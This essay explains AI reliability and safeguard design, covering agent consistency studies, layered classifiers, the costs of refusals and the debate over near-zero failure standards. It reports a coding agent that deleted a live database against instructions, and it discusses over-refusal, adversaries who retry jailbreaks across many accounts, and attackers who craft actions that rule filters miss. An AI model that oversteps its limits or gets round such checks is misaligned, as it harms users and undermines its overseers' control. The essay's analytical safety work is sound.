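Retrying helps the ordinary user. If the first answer is obviously bad, the second has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad too. But the user has to notice the mistake, which is hard with a plausible answer about medicine or tax. Someone in a crisis may also act on the first reply.

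An adversary who receives 999 refusals loses only time, and may need only one success. The average quality of the responses is almost irrelevant in this case. The developer needs to know how many attempts an adversary can make and how useful the best response would be.

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, even without an adversary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can reject the bad ones, but an unattended agent's mistakes take effect immediately.

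### Has reliability kept up with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way when conditions are the same, and robustness means coping with changes such as a reworded instruction or a failed tool. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, which they define narrowly, depends on how often the agent breaks operating rules and how severe the consequences are.

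One framework divides consistency into three parts. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions and their order across runs, which matters to anyone auditing the work. Resource consistency measures how much the cost varies, since an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for.

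If p is the success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, even though their average accuracy is the same. The score is less useful for rare failures. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time still scores 0.96, and the researchers ran each task only five times, which would usually miss a 1% failure rate.

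The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks (τ-bench) and general assistant tasks (GAIA). Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and their stated confidence matched their accuracy better, but outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

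Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only at 100%, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. This is a sound reply to the objection that models will become reliable on their own as they improve. However, the study used two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and did not test adversarial attacks, so its results provide little evidence about refusals.

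They keep safety out of the overall reliability score, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a severe one. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with minor violations in 4%. A company that cannot tolerate a deleted database should count severe violations separately.

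### Why an agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. For roughly four tasks in ten, the agent could do the work but didn't do it every time.

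The researchers tested randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan as possible causes of inconsistency. In three smaller models, removing randomness from the choice of tokens raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Small differences on the screen can still make a deterministic agent act differently. Cosmetic changes to the screen cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

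Clearer instructions helped more reliably. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success. In separate tests with the original instructions, they allowed up to five retries, either telling the agent only that it had failed or explaining what was wrong. These are the shares of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with explanations |
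|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Some apparent inconsistency comes from a reasonable agent guessing differently about what the user wants. The gains from clarifications and explanations are probably larger than a real user would see, because the researchers wrote them using the tests' own scoring rules. Retrying is also safe only if the failed run did no lasting damage, so an agent that is about to delete files should ask its clarifying question first.

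Changes of plan also mattered but were harder to fix. Giving agents a plan based on their earlier runs and then refining it raised GPT-5's share from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan and rose only to 66.2% with the refined one.

### When safeguards multiply

A developer can also leave the model's failure rate alone and add a second system that catches failures. If the two layers miss harmful cases independently, their miss rates multiply, just as false alarm rates do when two judges have to agree. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but the combined failure rate is still 10% if they always fail on the same cases.

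Most real systems fall in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates failures with a shared cause from the rest. For two layers, this gives

combined miss rate = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q_1 × q_2,

where q_cc is the chance that one cause defeats both layers, and q_1 and q_2 are their miss rates otherwise. If q_1 and q_2 are both 1%, a shared cause that occurs just 0.1% of the time raises the combined rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. Improving either layer by itself would then hardly help.

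In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the layers were supposed to block.

| Layers | Separate miss rates | Combined rate if independent | Measured combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
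| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge only halved the miss rate, while the rules cut it by a factor of eight despite being less accurate than either judge. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, so this difference doesn't show that the judges share a flaw. The measurement also included no adversary who adapted to the defences. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and on one unfamiliar set of cases the rules missed 52.9% even without an attacker.

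Using different models may not guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. This is a reason to combine a judge model with something that works differently, such as a fixed limit on payments.

Safeguards can still be very effective. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters on a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and the probes on Claude Opus 5 described earlier also reduced successful attacks. But not every two-stage system multiplies miss rates. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute, checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so two stages that each independently miss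 5% would miss almost 10% together. This design keeps needless refusals low because the system blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it.

### The price of refusing more

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that refuses 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a system handling a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000 of them, some correctly. If those refusals prevented all 1,000 daily failures in the earlier example, the system would refuse about 500 requests for each failure it prevented.

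Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. If a harmful response costs H and a needless refusal costs C, blocking a request makes sense when its probability P of being harmful satisfies

P × H > (1 − P) × C.

If H is 1,000 times C, this means blocking any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If H is a million times C, it means blocking requests that are almost certainly innocent.

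Anthropic made this choice with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer, which lowers C. In August the company retrained the classifier and reduced these diversions by about 85%. It says the new version still generally catches dangerous research, but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through. Professional work in virology and drug development remained blocked, which is a loss if the model could have helped find a treatment.

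Strict safeguards can also hinder safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or diverted them to the weaker model.

Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%. The trade-off still exists within a single system, because making a classifier more sensitive catches more of both kinds of prompt. But some models are much better than others at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and better judgement can reduce both errors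 at once.

### Near zero or low enough?

The case for a near-zero standard is strongest when one failure could cause mass harm, which agrees with Christiano's view of catastrophes. Dung and Mai argue that catastrophic risks require extremely high safety, and Rabanser and colleagues would rule out any worsening in safety, whatever the gains elsewhere. Aviation is a precedent, since US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

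The main difficulty is proving that a model meets such a standard. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion samples without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested. At a billion responses a day, that rate would still allow about one failure a day.

The other view is that a model doesn't have to be nearly perfect if the system around it limits the damage. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The company relies on several layers of defense, including later analysis of patterns of misuse, and gives a less restricted model only to selected partners. It also proposes scoring jailbreaks partly by effort, so that one needing many retries counts as less severe than one that works on the first try. That is reasonable when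 a person makes each attempt, but less so when software can make thousands with little extra effort.

Detecting repeated attempts can greatly reduce the risk from one adversary. Suppose a model complies with one attempt in 1,000, and the provider notices one failed attempt in ten and closes an account after noticing three. The adversary has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 63% over 1,000 unrestricted attempts. With 20 accounts, however, the chance rises to about 45%. Detection also comes too late if the first successful response contains everything the adversary needs.

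Reversible actions do the same for agents. If only two of an agent's 100 actions can't be undone, a person can approve those two and leave the rest to the agent. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per action, the chance of a permanent mistake without review is about 0.2% per task. A reviewer who catches nine in ten mistakes lowers it to about 0.02%. This works only if the system correctly identifies which actions are permanent.

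The two sides disagree mainly about whether these controls can be trusted to prevent severe harm, and less about how much of it is acceptable. For a hosted model that handles refunds, a small failure rate is probably good enough if spending is limited and payments can be reversed. For help with biological weapons, the near-zero standard is more convincing, but it should apply to the whole system, including who has access. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can remove the filters and make unlimited attempts. The only remaining safeguard is then the model's own refusals, which further training may also weaken.
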